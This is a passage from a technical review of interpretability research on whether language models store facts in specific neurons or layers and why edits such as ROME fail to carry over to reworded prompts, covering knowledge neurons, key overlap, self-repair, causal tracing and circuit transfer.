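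| Facts | Neurons erased | Answer lost on original wording | Answer lost on other wordings | Unrelated answers kept | Rise in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent | One wording's | 28% | 30% | 83% | 4% |
| Consistent | Union | 30% | 35% | 80% | 18% |
| Inconsistent | One wording's | 34% | 4% | 90% | 5% |
| Inconsistent | Union | 36% | 40% | 50% | 105% |

For inconsistent facts, erasing the neurons tied to one wording had little effect on the other wordings. GPT-2 showed the same gap, with 9% for inconsistent facts and 47% for consistent ones. When the team tried to replace answers in Llama-3-8B instead of erasing them, the new answer carried over to 8% of the other wordings for inconsistent facts and 29% for consistent ones.

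The rival reading predicts this result, but the experiment is a less independent check than it seems. A neuron scores high on a wording because zeroing it would lower the answer's probability for that wording. The facts were classed as inconsistent because different neurons scored high on their other wordings. Poor transfer was therefore already likely, and the erasure mainly confirms that the scores remain informative when many neurons are zeroed at once.

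Erasing the union of the neurons used by any wording raised the share of reworded answers that disappeared from 4% to 40%. But perplexity more than doubled, and half of the answers to unrelated questions changed. Since unrelated answers were affected more than reworded ones, much of the apparent success may just be damage to the model. Results for Llama-2-7B were similar. GPT-2 was the only model in which the reworded questions clearly suffered more, losing 60% of their answers while 30% of unrelated answers changed, but its perplexity tripled. Trying to repair a fact by changing every neuron that any wording uses would probably cause similar damage, at least with a method as blunt as zeroing weights.

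Even on the original prompt, which was used to identify the neurons, Llama-3-8B still gave the right answer about two thirds of the time. So these neurons were usually not the only part of the model that produced the answer for that wording.

### Spare copies of a fact

One explanation is that the model can produce the same answer to a prompt in more than one way. *Journey to the Center of the Knowledge Neurons* (2023) describes cases in which zeroing either of two neurons alone has little effect, but zeroing both sharply lowers the answer's probability. *Cracking Factual Knowledge* (2024) extends the idea from pairs to larger groups, each of which can express the fact independently. A survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), notes that information can be spread redundantly over many components, depending on the input.

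When a model holds several copies of a fact, a researcher has to disable every copy the prompt can use to erase the fact, but may need to strengthen only one to repair it. Low success at erasing a fact in one place therefore doesn't imply that a repair there would fail. However, if different wordings use different copies, a repair to one copy may not carry over to other wordings.

### Attention as a selector

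Different wordings may use different neurons, and Chen and colleagues propose that attention determines which ones become active. In each attention head, they looked for token positions that received unusually high total attention from the rest of the prompt, which they called knowledge synapses. They then suppressed or strengthened the attention these positions received.

Suppressing the attention scores sharply lowered the activations of the neurons found for that wording and also lowered the probability of the right answer. Neurons found for other wordings of the fact changed little, as did randomly chosen ones. Strengthening the same scores had a much smaller effect on the answer. The researchers' explanation is that attention was already selecting the right neurons, which left little to improve. The pattern was the same for consistent and inconsistent facts.

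Chen and colleagues' query localization assumption holds that the neurons used to recall a fact depend on the wording of the query, and that attention selects them. If so, a recall error could arise because attention fails to activate the right neurons for one wording, and the correct repair would be to restore that selection. They did not test this on wrong answers.

Their attention experiment also has a simpler explanation. Suppressing attention keeps information about the subject and the relation from reaching the later MLP layers. Neurons that respond to this information become less active, while neurons that were not responding to the prompt have no activity to lose. The result therefore shows that the neurons depend on attention, but not that attention selects between stored copies.

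### Neurons that score well on every wording

Chen and colleagues also used their hypothesis to choose neurons for editing. Their consistency-aware method calculates each neuron's average score over all wordings, μ, and the standard deviation of those scores, σ, and ranks the neurons by

$$CAS = 0.7\mu - 0.3\sigma$$

A neuron ranks high if it matters to a similar degree for most wordings. On inconsistent facts in Llama-3-8B, erasing the neurons chosen this way removed the answer from 30% of the other wordings, compared with 4% for neurons chosen from one wording. The model kept 88% of its unrelated answers, and perplexity rose by only 9%. The average of the three success measures was 0.51, compared with 0.43 for one wording's neurons and 0.42 for the union. Success on the original wording stayed at 34%.

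In a further test, the team edited 100 facts one after another and repeated this five times. The edits carried over to 41% of other wordings on average, compared with 8% when the team edited the neurons for a single wording, although the results varied a lot between runs. The model also kept fewer of its unrelated answers, 39% compared with 48% for the single-wording edits.

Chen and colleagues take these gains as support for their hypothesis, but the gains also count against its strongest form. If an inconsistent fact had separate neurons for each wording, no small set could affect most wordings without the damage that came with the union. The new method found sets that came close to the union's effect on other wordings with a fraction of the damage. Some neurons must therefore matter for several wordings of these facts, even though they contributed little to the consistency score. A neuron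 that falls just short of the cut-off on every wording would fit this pattern, because it has a high and steady average but is in none of the sets $N_i$.

### How much the scoring method matters

Cut-offs can also exaggerate differences. A neuron that narrowly passes on one wording and narrowly fails on the next counts as a change, although its contribution has barely changed. Chen and colleagues tried to guard against such errors by using the loose score and requiring three methods to agree. But all three methods are versions of integrated gradients, so they may well have the same errors.

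Different scoring rules can pick out different parts of the network. *Neuron-Level Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (2023) ranked the neurons in Llama-7B by how much they raised the answer's probability, and this ranking picked out layers 23 to 31. Ranking them by how much they raised the answer's log probability also picked out neurons from as early as layer 17.

The consistency score lacks a comparison with changes that have nothing to do with wording. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) makes this comparison for circuits in tasks where a model judges texts, and finds that rewording the instruction changed a circuit about as much as drawing a new sample of data did. For knowledge neurons, one could put an irrelevant sentence before the question, keep the question's wording the same, and see how many neurons change. One could also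 compare different facts in the same template. If "The capital of Australia is" shared more neurons with "The capital of Canada is" than with another question about Canberra, the neurons would mainly reflect the template. Until someone makes these comparisons, the 77% figure should be read as the share of facts for which this family of methods finds different neurons across wordings, which may be higher than the share for which the model works differently.

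### Niu and colleagues' objections

Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, go further and doubt that the neurons store facts at all. They applied the method of Dai and colleagues to grammar, using BERT and sentences such as "Carl cures those horses". One neuron mattered for "this" and "that", and another for "these" and "those". Zeroing the plural neuron also made other plural words, such as "several", less likely, although the search had not included them. It had the same effect on "scattered", which can precede a singular noun but more often precedes a plural one. The neurons seem to reflect which words tend to occur together as much as they reflect grammatical rules.

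Changing these neurons overturned at most 5.2% of the model's predictions across four sets of grammar tests. For facts, Niu and colleagues cite an earlier evaluation in which editing knowledge neurons succeeded in 1.66% to 47.86% of cases, depending on the model and the dataset. They conclude that the neurons concentrate a lot of information but that the rest of the network still determines the answer, which fits the one-third success rate in Llama-3-8B.

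They also tested ROME, whose edits to a middle MLP layer usually survive paraphrasing. After an edit, GPT-2 XL completed "To treat my toothache, I should see a" with "lawyer". When they replaced "toothache" with "tooth pain", it went back to "dentist". In larger tests on GPT-2 XL and Llama-2-7B, the edits worked on the original prompt in 96–100% of cases but did much worse with synonyms or reversed questions.

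The synonym failures make sense because ROME takes its key from the subject's last token, so a new name for the subject produces a different key. Standard paraphrase tests miss this weakness because they keep the name. For example, a ROME repair could work for every sentence that contains "Australia" and fail for "the Land Down Under".

Niu and colleagues say that MLP layers store "token expression patterns" rather than knowledge. They argue that a system that knew Rome was the capital of Canada would also accept the statement in reverse. This is a demanding standard, because models often cannot reverse facts they learned in ordinary training either. Finding grammar in single neurons also does not rule out finding facts there, because the same mechanism might serve both. The more serious objection for anyone attempting a repair is that changing the neurons seldom changes the answer.

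### Neurons near the answer and neurons at the subject

*Darkness Visible* (Balogh, 2026) repeated the search for knowledge neurons in the last layer of GPT-2 Small, using 20 factual prompts. Eight neurons appeared among the top 20 for at least 16 of the prompts. Zeroing each prompt's top 20 neurons made the right answer more likely for 17 prompts and raised its probability by an average of 8 percentage points across all 20. Balogh concludes that these neurons regulate the output rather than store facts, and that facts reach the last layer through attention.

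The increase is puzzling, because zeroing a neuron with a high positive score should by definition lower the answer's probability. Perhaps the 20 neurons interact, or the ranking included neurons with negative scores. The test also covers only one layer of one small model, and Balogh accepts that middle MLP layers promote correct attributes. The result still adds to the suspicion that neurons close to the output are the wrong place to look for a fact, because they can change with the wording while the fact stays where it is.

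Studying individual neurons may also obscure what different wordings of a fact have in common. A neuron often responds to several unrelated facts, and a fact may correspond to a pattern across many neurons. Chen, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *The Knowledge Microscope*, used sparse autoencoders, networks trained to break activations down into such patterns, called features. They taught two Gemma-2 models 1,500 invented private facts in six wordings each and then erased them. Erasing by features carried over to about 70% of other wordings, compared with about 25% for neurons, and did less harm to unrelated answers. The models learned these facts in extra training, so the result may not hold for facts from their original training. If it does, some of the failures that look like separate storage come from analysing the network by neurons rather than features.

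The best evidence for a shared component comes from measuring neurons earlier in the prompt. Dai and colleagues scored neurons only at the blank, where the answer goes, and *Knowledge Localization* kept the settings of the methods it borrowed. In *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026) measured them at the last token of the subject. For each of 200 well-known people and places, they searched for the neuron that responded most strongly and consistently across prompts such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The role of Donald Trump". In Qwen2.5-7B, 99% of these neurons were in the first six layers.

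Reversing and amplifying the neuron for Barack Obama cut the model's recall score for facts about Obama from 1.0 to 0.12, while its score for Trump stayed at 0.996. Of the 200 neurons, 131 affected their own subject in this way. The researchers also replaced the subject's name with "X" and set the neuron's activation by hand. On 109 questions that the model could answer with the name present, the right answer returned to its top five predictions 63% of the time, compared with 2% when they used another subject's neuron. They usually found the same neuron when the name was misspelled, shortened to an acronym or written in another language. *One Mind, Many Tongues* (2024) presents a separate scoring method for other languages.

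These neurons identify the subject and do not hold a particular fact about it, so finding them does not prove that the model stores "Canberra" in one place. But if a recall error occurs because the model fails to recognise the subject, a repair at such a neuron should help with every wording, as strengthening a weak lookup would. Yona and colleagues found weaker effects in the other six models they tested, and all 200 subjects were popular, whereas recall errors are most common for obscure subjects.

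## The view that the diagnosis can be right although the repair fails

The first two views both treat a failed repair as evidence about where the model keeps the fact. On a third view, the researchers may have found the right component but changed it in a way that works for only some prompts. Suppose the Canberra error occurs because a middle MLP layer adds too little information about the capital when it processes "Australia". A repair could strengthen that information, but only when the layer's input is close to its input on the first prompt. On a reworded prompt, the same layer may still cause the error while the repair has almost no effect.

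Researchers could use this reasoning to defend any diagnosis after any failed repair, so it needs evidence. They can measure how much of the repair reaches the new prompt and check whether a different repair to the same component works there.

### How much of a ROME edit reaches another prompt

ROME gives the simplest case, because its effect on another prompt follows from its formula. Let $k_1$ be the key used for the edit and $v$ the new value. The residual $r = v - Wk_1$ is what the edit has to add to the layer's old output. Written out in full, the edited matrix is

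$$\hat{W} = W + \frac{r\,(C^{-1}k_1)^T}{k_1^T C^{-1} k_1}$$

Another prompt produces a different key, $k_2$. Multiplying the edited matrix by this key gives

$$\hat{W}k_2 = Wk_2 + \alpha r, \qquad \alpha = \frac{k_1^T C^{-1} k_2}{k_1^T C^{-1} k_1}$$

The layer therefore returns its old output plus a fraction α of the residual. This fraction measures how much the two keys overlap.

Suppose each key has only two numbers and *C* is the identity matrix, so that it drops out of the formula. If $k_1 = (1, 0)$ and $k_2 = (0.8, 0.6)$, then α is 0.8 and most of the residual arrives. If $k_2 = (0.1, 0.995)$, α is only 0.1. Suppose also that "Sydney" leads "Canberra" by 2 logits before the repair, and that the full residual shifts the balance by 5 logits towards "Canberra". If the shift is proportional to α, the first key gives a shift of 4 logits, which puts "Canberra" ahead by 2. The second gives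 a shift of 0.5, which leaves "Sydney" ahead by 1.5. The same edit to the same layer therefore fixes one prompt and fails on the other. In a real model, the later layers are not linear, so the shift would only roughly follow α.

The matrix *C* matters too, because it discounts directions that most keys share. The keys (3, 1) and (3, −1) look similar, and α would be 0.8 if *C* were the identity matrix. But if the first number is large in nearly every key, *C* might be a diagonal matrix with entries 9 and 1. Then α is 0, and none of the residual reaches the second prompt.

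Key overlap can explain why an edit fails on a new prompt when the text before the subject changes, when the subject has a different name, or when the prompt is in another language. It cannot explain a failure when only the text after the subject changes, because no position in the prompt can draw on later ones. For example, "Australia's capital is the city of" and "Australia is governed from the city of" have the same key at "Australia", so ROME adds the same vector to both at that token.

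### Measured overlap

Yan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Keys to Robust Edits*, measured this overlap in LLaMA-2 for subjects from CounterFact. Giving the subject another name, such as "Republic of Slovenia" for "Slovenia", generally lowered it from 1 to below 0.4, and sometimes to the level of unrelated keys. Adding 512 tokens of unrelated text lowered it to between 0.2 and 0.9.

The success rate of ROME edits fell in the same order. The new answer became the model's top prediction in every case with the original wording, in 90% of cases with the long text, and in 61% with a renamed subject, so many edits must have worked despite low overlap. This is probably because ROME's new values are much larger than the ones they replace, so a fraction of the change can be enough. Even larger values would help with distant keys, but would also do more damage to unrelated subjects whose keys are close.

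To improve the match, Yan and colleagues trained a small add-on module that moves the keys for a subject's different names towards the key used for the edit. They trained it only to align keys, without using the new answers. Success on renamed subjects rose from 61% to 88% for names used in training, and from 63% to 76% for names that were not. This is good evidence for the third view, because the same layer could supply the new answer once the keys matched. On rewordings of the whole prompt, however, success rose only from 64% to 67%. Either the module aligned those keys poorly or something else causes most of these failures.

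He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions*, compared GPT-J's keys for original and rephrased prompts at different layers, using 500 items. The average cosine similarity fell from about 0.80 at layer 5 to about 0.50 at layer 25. Cosine similarity leaves out *C*, so 0.80 does not mean that 80% of the residual reaches the rephrased prompt, but transfer also got worse with depth. In one set of 240 edits, the model gave the new answer to a rephrased question 92.5% of the time after an edit at layer 5, 72.5% at layer 15 and 31.7% at layer 20.

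He and colleagues suggest that the diverging keys explain part of this decline. Late edits may also fail because many attention heads have already copied information from the subject by layer 20 of 28, which leaves the edit fewer ways to influence the answer.

They also tried writing the same fact into several layers at once. In a second set of edits, success on rephrased questions rose from 80% with layer 5 alone to 92% with six layers. But in a separate test on 100 CounterFact facts, the share of similar subjects that kept their correct answers fell from 76% to 17%, so the broader repair also changed many answers it should have left alone.

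### A memory addressed by words

In the memory studied in *User as Engram* (Li, 2026), a reworded question either reaches the stored fact or misses it. Li's models are small transformers with an added table. At each position, a fixed rule called a hash turns the last few tokens into row numbers, and the model adds the contents of those rows to the residual stream. To store a fact about a user, Li writes the answer into the roughly 16 rows that belong to one phrasing. A question that ends in different tokens leads to different rows.

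Li stored four facts in this way and tested each with five paraphrases. The model answered 10 of the 20 correctly, including four of the five about the user's doctor but only one of the five about the user's favourite spice. Paraphrases that ended in the same tokens as the original phrasing worked. Others, such as "I love the spice" in place of "My favorite spice is", failed to retrieve the stored answer. When Li stored each fact under all five phrasings, the model answered all 20 correctly.

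In this case, Li knew where the facts were because Li had put them there. The repairs failed because of how the table is addressed. An ordinary MLP has no exact addresses, and its keys overlap to varying degrees, so the 50% figure does not show how often repairs fail in other models.

The example also shows that the third view can come close to the view that a fact is not stored in a single place. If the whole table counts as one component, the diagnosis was right and the repair was too narrow. If each row counts as a component, different phrasings used different components. A diagnosis therefore has to specify how large a part of the network is at fault.

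### Self-repair

A repair can also carry over fully to the new prompt and still leave the answer unchanged, because later parts of the network offset it. Researchers call this self-repair, although it may work against the intended repair. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) describes it in factual recall. When the researchers disabled one attention layer, another compensated. Late MLP layers also tended to lower the score of the leading answer.

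Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured self-repair for single attention heads on ordinary text. They started from a head's direct effect, which is how much its output adds to the logit of the correct next token without passing through other components. They then replaced the head's output with its output on unrelated text and compared two changes:

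$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{direct effect}$$

For example, a head may contribute 0.5 directly to the correct token's logit. If removing that contribution lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3, which means later components have made up for more than half of the loss.

Many heads in the later layers of several model families showed self-repair, meaning that later components compensated when the head was removed. The compensation was usually incomplete, and it varied greatly from one token to the next, even for the same head. Sometimes the later components overcompensated, so removing the head raised the correct token's logit.

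Part of this compensation comes from rescaling. Before calculating its logits, the model divides the final vector by a number proportional to the vector's length. Removing a head tends to shorten the vector, so everything that remains is scaled up. If the correct token has a logit of 15, scaling up by 2% adds 0.3, as much as the self-repair in the example above. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this scaling may account for about 30% of self-repair. Another part comes from a few MLP neurons that normally cancel some of what earlier components add, and cancel less once the head is removed. Which neurons do this depends on the prompt, so the same change to a head could have different results on two wordings.

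These experiments removed outputs, but a repair usually adds or strengthens one. The same mechanisms could plausibly work in the other direction. A stronger head lengthens the final vector, which scales down the other contributions, and neurons that cancel part of a head's output may cancel more of it. Rushing and Nanda did not test this on wrong answers.

When a repair to an attention head at the final position works less well on a new wording, researchers could find out why by comparing the repair's direct effect under the original and new wordings. If the direct effect is equally large under both but the final logit moves less under the new one, later components are offsetting the repair. If the direct effect is smaller under the new wording, the repair doesn't suit the new prompt.

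### Where tracing points and where edits succeed

The third view separates the question of which component causes an error from the question of which change corrects it. Hase and colleagues tested how closely the two are related when they compared tracing with editing in GPT-J. They used ROME to insert a false answer for each fact at layer 6, the usual choice for this model, and at eight other layers from the first to the last. Their score was the gain in the false answer's probability as a share of the largest possible gain:

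$$\text{score} = \frac{P_{\text{after}} - P_{\text{before}}}{1 - P_{\text{before}}}$$

Facts with a stronger tracing effect at layer 6 were, if anything, slightly harder to edit there, with a correlation of −0.13. They should have been easier to edit if edits worked best where the model stores a fact. At most other layers, the correlation was close to zero.

ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation among the others for tracing to explain. The edits' scores on paraphrases varied more, which makes them a better test of transfer. The choice of layer explained 28% of that variation, and adding the tracing results raised this by 2.4 percentage points. The increase is unlikely to be due to chance, but it is too small to help anyone choose a layer.

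Hase and colleagues also tried changes that are closer to repairs. In one, they increased the probability of the correct answer instead of inserting a false one. Tracing explained at most about one percentage point more than the choice of layer already did. In another, which they call fact forcing, they hid the subject with noise and changed the weights so that the model gave the right answer anyway. Fact forcing is the closest to repairing a recall error, because the model has the fact but the input fails to bring it out. Tracing was most useful here, but it added no more than 3.2 points.

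"Does Localization Inform Editing?" concludes that tracing shows where the model carries information about a fact, but not where a change works best. This supports the view that a diagnosis can be right although the repair fails. But it also weakens the usual argument for a diagnosis, which is that the repair worked, because a repair can succeed in a component that did not cause the error.

Later studies have not restored a close link, although Guo and colleagues replied that methods other than output tracing may do better. In *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them*, Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026) edited facts at every layer of GPT-2 XL, LLaMA2-7B and Gemma3-12B. They compared the best layer for each fact with the best single layer for a whole dataset. On CounterFact, edits at the single layer succeeded in 98.7–100% of cases, depending on the model, compared with 100% for layers chosen fact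 by fact. The gap was wider on WikiBio, a dataset of biographical text, where edits to GPT-2 XL reached 83% with the single layer and 89% with layers chosen fact by fact. The layer chosen by causal tracing reached only 69% there. How well a layer works for editing thus seems to depend more on the model than on the fact, at least when edits are tested on the wording used to make them, as they were when Datta and colleagues chose the layers.

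Tracing may also give different results for different wordings. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) reports that tracing pointed to layers 16, 12 and 20 for three prompts linking the Eiffel Tower to Paris, and to layers 18 and 14 for two prompts about the Space Needle. These are only a few examples, but they suggest that a trace of one prompt is a poor basis for concluding that a single layer is responsible.

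The mismatch between tracing and editing varies between models. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) examines models that fill in hidden tokens over several steps instead of writing from left to right. In LLaDA, the layers with the strongest tracing effects were also the best to edit, with a correlation of 0.98. In Dream, the correlation was only 0.33, because edits worked well across a much wider range of layers than tracing had picked out. Both correlations are across layers, whereas Hase and colleagues compared individual facts, so even the high correlation does not contradict their result.

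### Finding the repair again on the new wording

To learn what a repair could have achieved on the new wording, researchers can try to derive a new repair for that wording, using the same method and the same amount of data. For example, a model might give 100 wrong answers on the new wording, each about a fact it can state under some other prompt, and the old repair might fix 20 of them.

| | Old repair fixes | Re-derived repair fixes | Old repair as a share of re-derived |
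|---|---|---|---|
| Case A | 20 | 80 | 25% |
| Case B | 20 | 20 | 100% |

In case A, most of the errors could be repaired, but the old repair achieved only a quarter of the possible improvement, so something about it was specific to the first wording. It may have changed the wrong component for the new wording, or changed the right component in a way that did not carry over, as when the new wording produces a key that overlaps little with the one used for a ROME edit.

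In case B, the old repair does as well as one made for the new wording, so there is no sign that it was specific to the original wording. Its 20% success rate is therefore not evidence that it fixed only a route. The other 80 errors may remain because the method is too weak for this wording, because later components offset its effect, or because the cause lies in a part of the network that the method cannot change.

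It also matters which errors each repair fixes. In case B, the two repairs might fix the same 20 answers or two entirely different sets. If the sets differ, the repairs do different things even though their scores are equal.

The comparison is fair only if the re-derived repair is tested on cases it was not derived from. ROME calculates a separate edit for each fact and builds the desired answer into it, so an edit derived on the new wording will almost always succeed on that wording. Li's 100% has the same weakness, because the test used the same phrasings that Li had used to write the facts. Nearly every old repair would look poor compared with such a result. It would be better to derive the new edit on one rewording and test it on another of the same kind. For a repair that applies one rule to all facts, such as doubling a head's output, researchers can derive the rule from half of the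 errors and count how many it fixes in the other half.

### Whether the new repair uses the same component

In case A, researchers still need to know where the re-derived repair acts. If it changes the same MLP layer as the old repair but uses a different key, that layer can correct the answer on both wordings. The diagnosis can then stand, and the old repair failed because of its form. If instead no repair to the old layer fixes more than 20 errors, and fixing 80 requires changing a different layer, the diagnosis does not extend to the new wording. The old repair may have fixed only one route to the fact, or the two wordings may rely on separate copies of it, and this control alone cannot show which.

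An unrestricted search may select a new component even when the old one would have worked just as well. Researchers therefore need to derive the new repair at least twice, once with the search limited to the old component and once without the limit.

Researchers also need to test components chosen at random, because a powerful enough method can produce the desired behaviour from many parts of a model. In the truthfulness experiments in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, the chosen attention heads clearly did better than random ones when the intervention was a simple shift along an average difference, but random heads matched them once the intervention was optimised. The experiments also included optimised interventions on 24 single heads picked at random, five of which steered the model about as well as fine-tuning the whole model.

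If repairs to the old component fix 80 errors on the new wording and repairs to random components of the same size fix 30, the diagnosis gains support. If repairs to the random components fix 75, the result mainly reflects the strength of the optimisation. Repairs to random components may work less well for factual recall than for truthfulness, because one general shift can make many answers more truthful, but the model still has to retrieve a specific answer to each factual question.

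## Whether reworded prompts use different mechanisms

The first two views imply that a model uses different components to reach or store a fact when the wording changes, but the third could be true even if the components stayed the same.

Researchers have looked for such differences by comparing circuits, which are subsets of a model's components and connections that reproduce most of its behaviour on a task. Most of these comparisons use grammar, copying or arithmetic, and few concern factual recall, but they still show what a difference between two circuits can mean.

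### Finding a circuit

Circuit discovery treats the model as a graph whose nodes are attention heads and MLP layers. An edge runs from each component to every later one that can read its output from the residual stream. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) uses a graph with 80,581 edges for Pythia-410M, a small model by current standards.

Researchers measure how much an edge matters using a clean and a corrupted prompt, as in activation patching. For "The capital of Australia is", the corrupted prompt might be "The capital of Canada is", and the score *M* might be the logit of "Canberra" minus the logit of "Ottawa". They run the clean prompt but replace the value sent along one edge with the value from the corrupted prompt. A larger drop in *M* means the edge matters more.

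Repeating this for every edge takes a long time, so edge attribution estimates all the effects at once from gradients:

$$s(e) = \left(a_e^{\text{clean}} - a_e^{\text{corrupted}}\right)\cdot\overline{\frac{\partial M}{\partial a_e}}$$

Here $a_e$ is the activation that edge *e* carries, and the bar marks an average of the gradient over several steps between the corrupted and the clean input. This version, called EAP-IG, applies integrated gradients to edges, as Dai and colleagues did to neurons. Researchers average the scores over many prompts and keep the edges with the largest absolute scores. A slower method, ACDC, tests the edges one by one and removes each edge if doing so changes the output by less than a set amount.

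The usual check on a circuit is its faithfulness. The researcher lets only the circuit's edges carry clean values, gives all other edges corrupted ones, and calculates

$$f(C) = \frac{M_C - M_\varnothing}{M_G - M_\varnothing}$$

where $M_C$ is the score with the circuit alone, $M_G$ the score of the full model and $M_\varnothing$ the score when every edge is corrupted. Suppose "Canberra" leads "Ottawa" by 4 logits in the full model and trails by 4 when every edge carries the Canadian values. If the circuit alone gives "Canberra" a lead of 2, its faithfulness is (2 + 4)/(4 + 4), or 0.75.

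### Overlap and transfer

Given a circuit for each of two wordings, researchers can compare which edges the circuits contain. The usual measure of this structural similarity is the Jaccard index, the number of edges in both circuits divided by the number in at least one:

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

Two circuits of 100 edges each that share 50 have an index of 50/150, or 0.33. An index of 0.5 means that circuits of equal size share two thirds of their edges.

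The alternative is to compare what the circuits can do. The researcher runs the model on the second wording with only the first wording's circuit intact, then compares the result with a baseline run in which only the second wording's own circuit is intact. This test resembles comparing an old repair with a re-derived one.

The two measures can give conflicting results. Suppose two parallel edges carry the same information and the model needs only one of them. Searches on the two wordings might keep different edges. The resulting circuits would overlap less than if both searches had kept the same edge, but each circuit would work on both wordings.

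### Circuits that group by template

*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) provides the strongest structural evidence that reworded prompts use different mechanisms. It tests GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M on three tasks. In subject–verb agreement, the model must choose a verb that agrees with its subject in number. In indirect object identification (IOI), it completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave the bottle to", where the answer is "Mary". In the third task, it must give a number greater than the one in the prompt.

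In one study, researchers took 1,000 prompts per task, written in several templates, and identified a circuit for each prompt separately. On subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 small, the templates fell into two groups, with substantial overlap between circuits in the same group and almost no shared edges across groups. Circuits also depended on the template in the other tasks and in Pythia-160M.

Wu and colleagues conclude that a complete circuit for a task may be out of reach, because the number of possible templates is unlimited. They also warn that changing a known circuit may have unexpected effects on untested templates. In their one example, they used the circuit from one prompt to push the model towards plural verbs on another prompt, and it moved towards singular verbs instead. Their other evidence about templates shows that the searches found different edges, but not whether the circuit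 from one group of templates would work on the other.

They also tried models trained to have few nonzero weights, hoping this would force the models to use the same circuit for different templates. As the models became sparser, the circuits for different templates did overlap more, but the circuits for different tasks also overlapped more, to a similar extent. The models may therefore have packed separate mechanisms into the same components.

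Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, studied both which edges matter and what passes along them. Their method finds the small parts of earlier components' outputs that cause an attention head to attend to a particular token. They call these parts signals. They applied the method to IOI prompts with two orders of names and 15 surface wordings, such as sentences that begin with "While" or "Then".

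In GPT-2 small, the circuits split cleanly by the order of the names, and the surface wording made no clear difference. In Pythia-160M, the circuits formed smaller groups that followed the surface wording. The same rewording may therefore change the circuit in one model but not in another. In a version of the task in four languages, the circuits of mGPT, a multilingual model, grouped first by name order and then by language within those groups.

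In GPT-2 small, one late attention head copied the answer under both name orders, but it received very different signals in each. When the answer was the second of the two names, four earlier heads marked it as the second item in a pair. When the answer came first, the late head used more general cues about parallel structure. These descriptions are only suggestive because a language model wrote them, but the difference between the signals was measurable without them. Listing the components shared by both orders would not have shown this difference.

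This result also fits the third view. A repair that strengthened the late head's response to the "second item" signal would target the right head, but would probably fail if the names swapped places.

The method does not trace what led an MLP layer to produce a signal, so it would miss much of how the model looks up a fact. It could still follow how attention heads move the fact to the end of the prompt.

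### Transfer between variants of a task

Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, tested whether circuits found on one version of a task work on other versions. They used GPT-2 small, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, and wrote 32 variants of four tasks. The tasks were indirect object identification (IOI), addition, completing a repeated sequence, and entity binding, in which the model reads which object is in each box and then names the object in one of them.

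Each circuit consisted of the 5% of edges with the highest scores. Rai and colleagues counted a transfer as failed if the transferred circuit did worse on the new variant than that variant's own circuit, by more than random variation between test prompts could explain. They tested transfer in both directions for 136 pairs of variants.

| Task | Transfer both ways | One way only | Neither way |
|---|---|---|---|
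| IOI | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Fewer than a third of the 136 pairs transferred both ways, but only 7 failed completely. Entity binding supplied 101 of the pairs, so the totals mostly reflect that task. Its variants included questions about objects at different positions in the list. In Qwen2.5-7B, the circuit for questions about the first object had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions and 0.27 on questions about the eighth. Other variants changed the number of people in a sentence or replaced names with letters. Many of these changes went well beyond rewording, so simple paraphrases may transfer more often.

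When transfer between two prompt variants works in only one direction, one variant may need everything the other needs and something more, or the two may have different mechanisms that partly overlap. If the first explanation is right, it matters which wording researchers use to find a repair. Suppose an easier wording depends on components A, B and C, and a harder one depends on those three and D. A repair found on the easier wording acts on a component that both use, so it is more likely to carry over than a repair to D found on the harder wording, which does nothing for the easier one.

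Overlap would have predicted these results poorly. The median Jaccard index was 0.54 for pairs that transferred both ways and 0.55 for pairs that transferred one way. It was lower, at 0.45, only for the few pairs that did not transfer at all.

Rai and colleagues also found that a single circuit can work on two kinds of prompt by combining two mechanisms. In Llama-3.1-8B, the circuit for addition had a faithfulness of −0.17 on entity binding, and the circuit for entity binding scored 0.12 on addition. A circuit found by searching on an equal mixture of the two tasks scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on entity binding. Of this circuit's edges, 15% appeared only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the entity-binding circuit and 28% in both.

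The same thing could happen to a researcher who averages edge scores over ten wordings of a fact. The resulting circuit might work on all ten and still contain a separate mechanism for each. To find out, the researcher has to derive circuits from one wording at a time and test them on the others. When nobody knows how to divide the prompts, Rai and colleagues propose a version of this method that groups them by their edge scores before looking for circuits.

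### Moving activations between sentences

Running a circuit on a new wording tests whether the same connections are enough to produce the answer. Copying the circuit's activations from one wording into another is a more demanding test, because it works only if both wordings represent the information in a compatible way. Yao, Boguraev and colleagues did this for subject–verb agreement in Pythia-1B in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026). Using sentence openings such as "The key to the cabinet", after which the model must choose between "is" and "are", they reduced the main route for information about whether the subject is singular or plural to 18 neurons and one attention head.

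They then ran a sentence with a singular subject and overwrote the circuit's activations with those from a sentence with a plural subject, or the reverse. A score of 100% means the model's preference between the verbs shifts as far as it would if the subject itself had changed. The circuit scored 84% within the original template and 72–97% between that template and two others with relative clauses, so activations from one template could largely replace those from another.

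The exception was a template with nothing between the subject and the verb, as in "The key is". Activations from the other templates reached 85–93% when transferred to these short sentences, but activations from the short sentences reached only 53–59% in the longer ones. Transfers between short sentences reached 78%, so their activations carried the subject's grammatical number, but perhaps in a form too weak or too different for the longer sentences.

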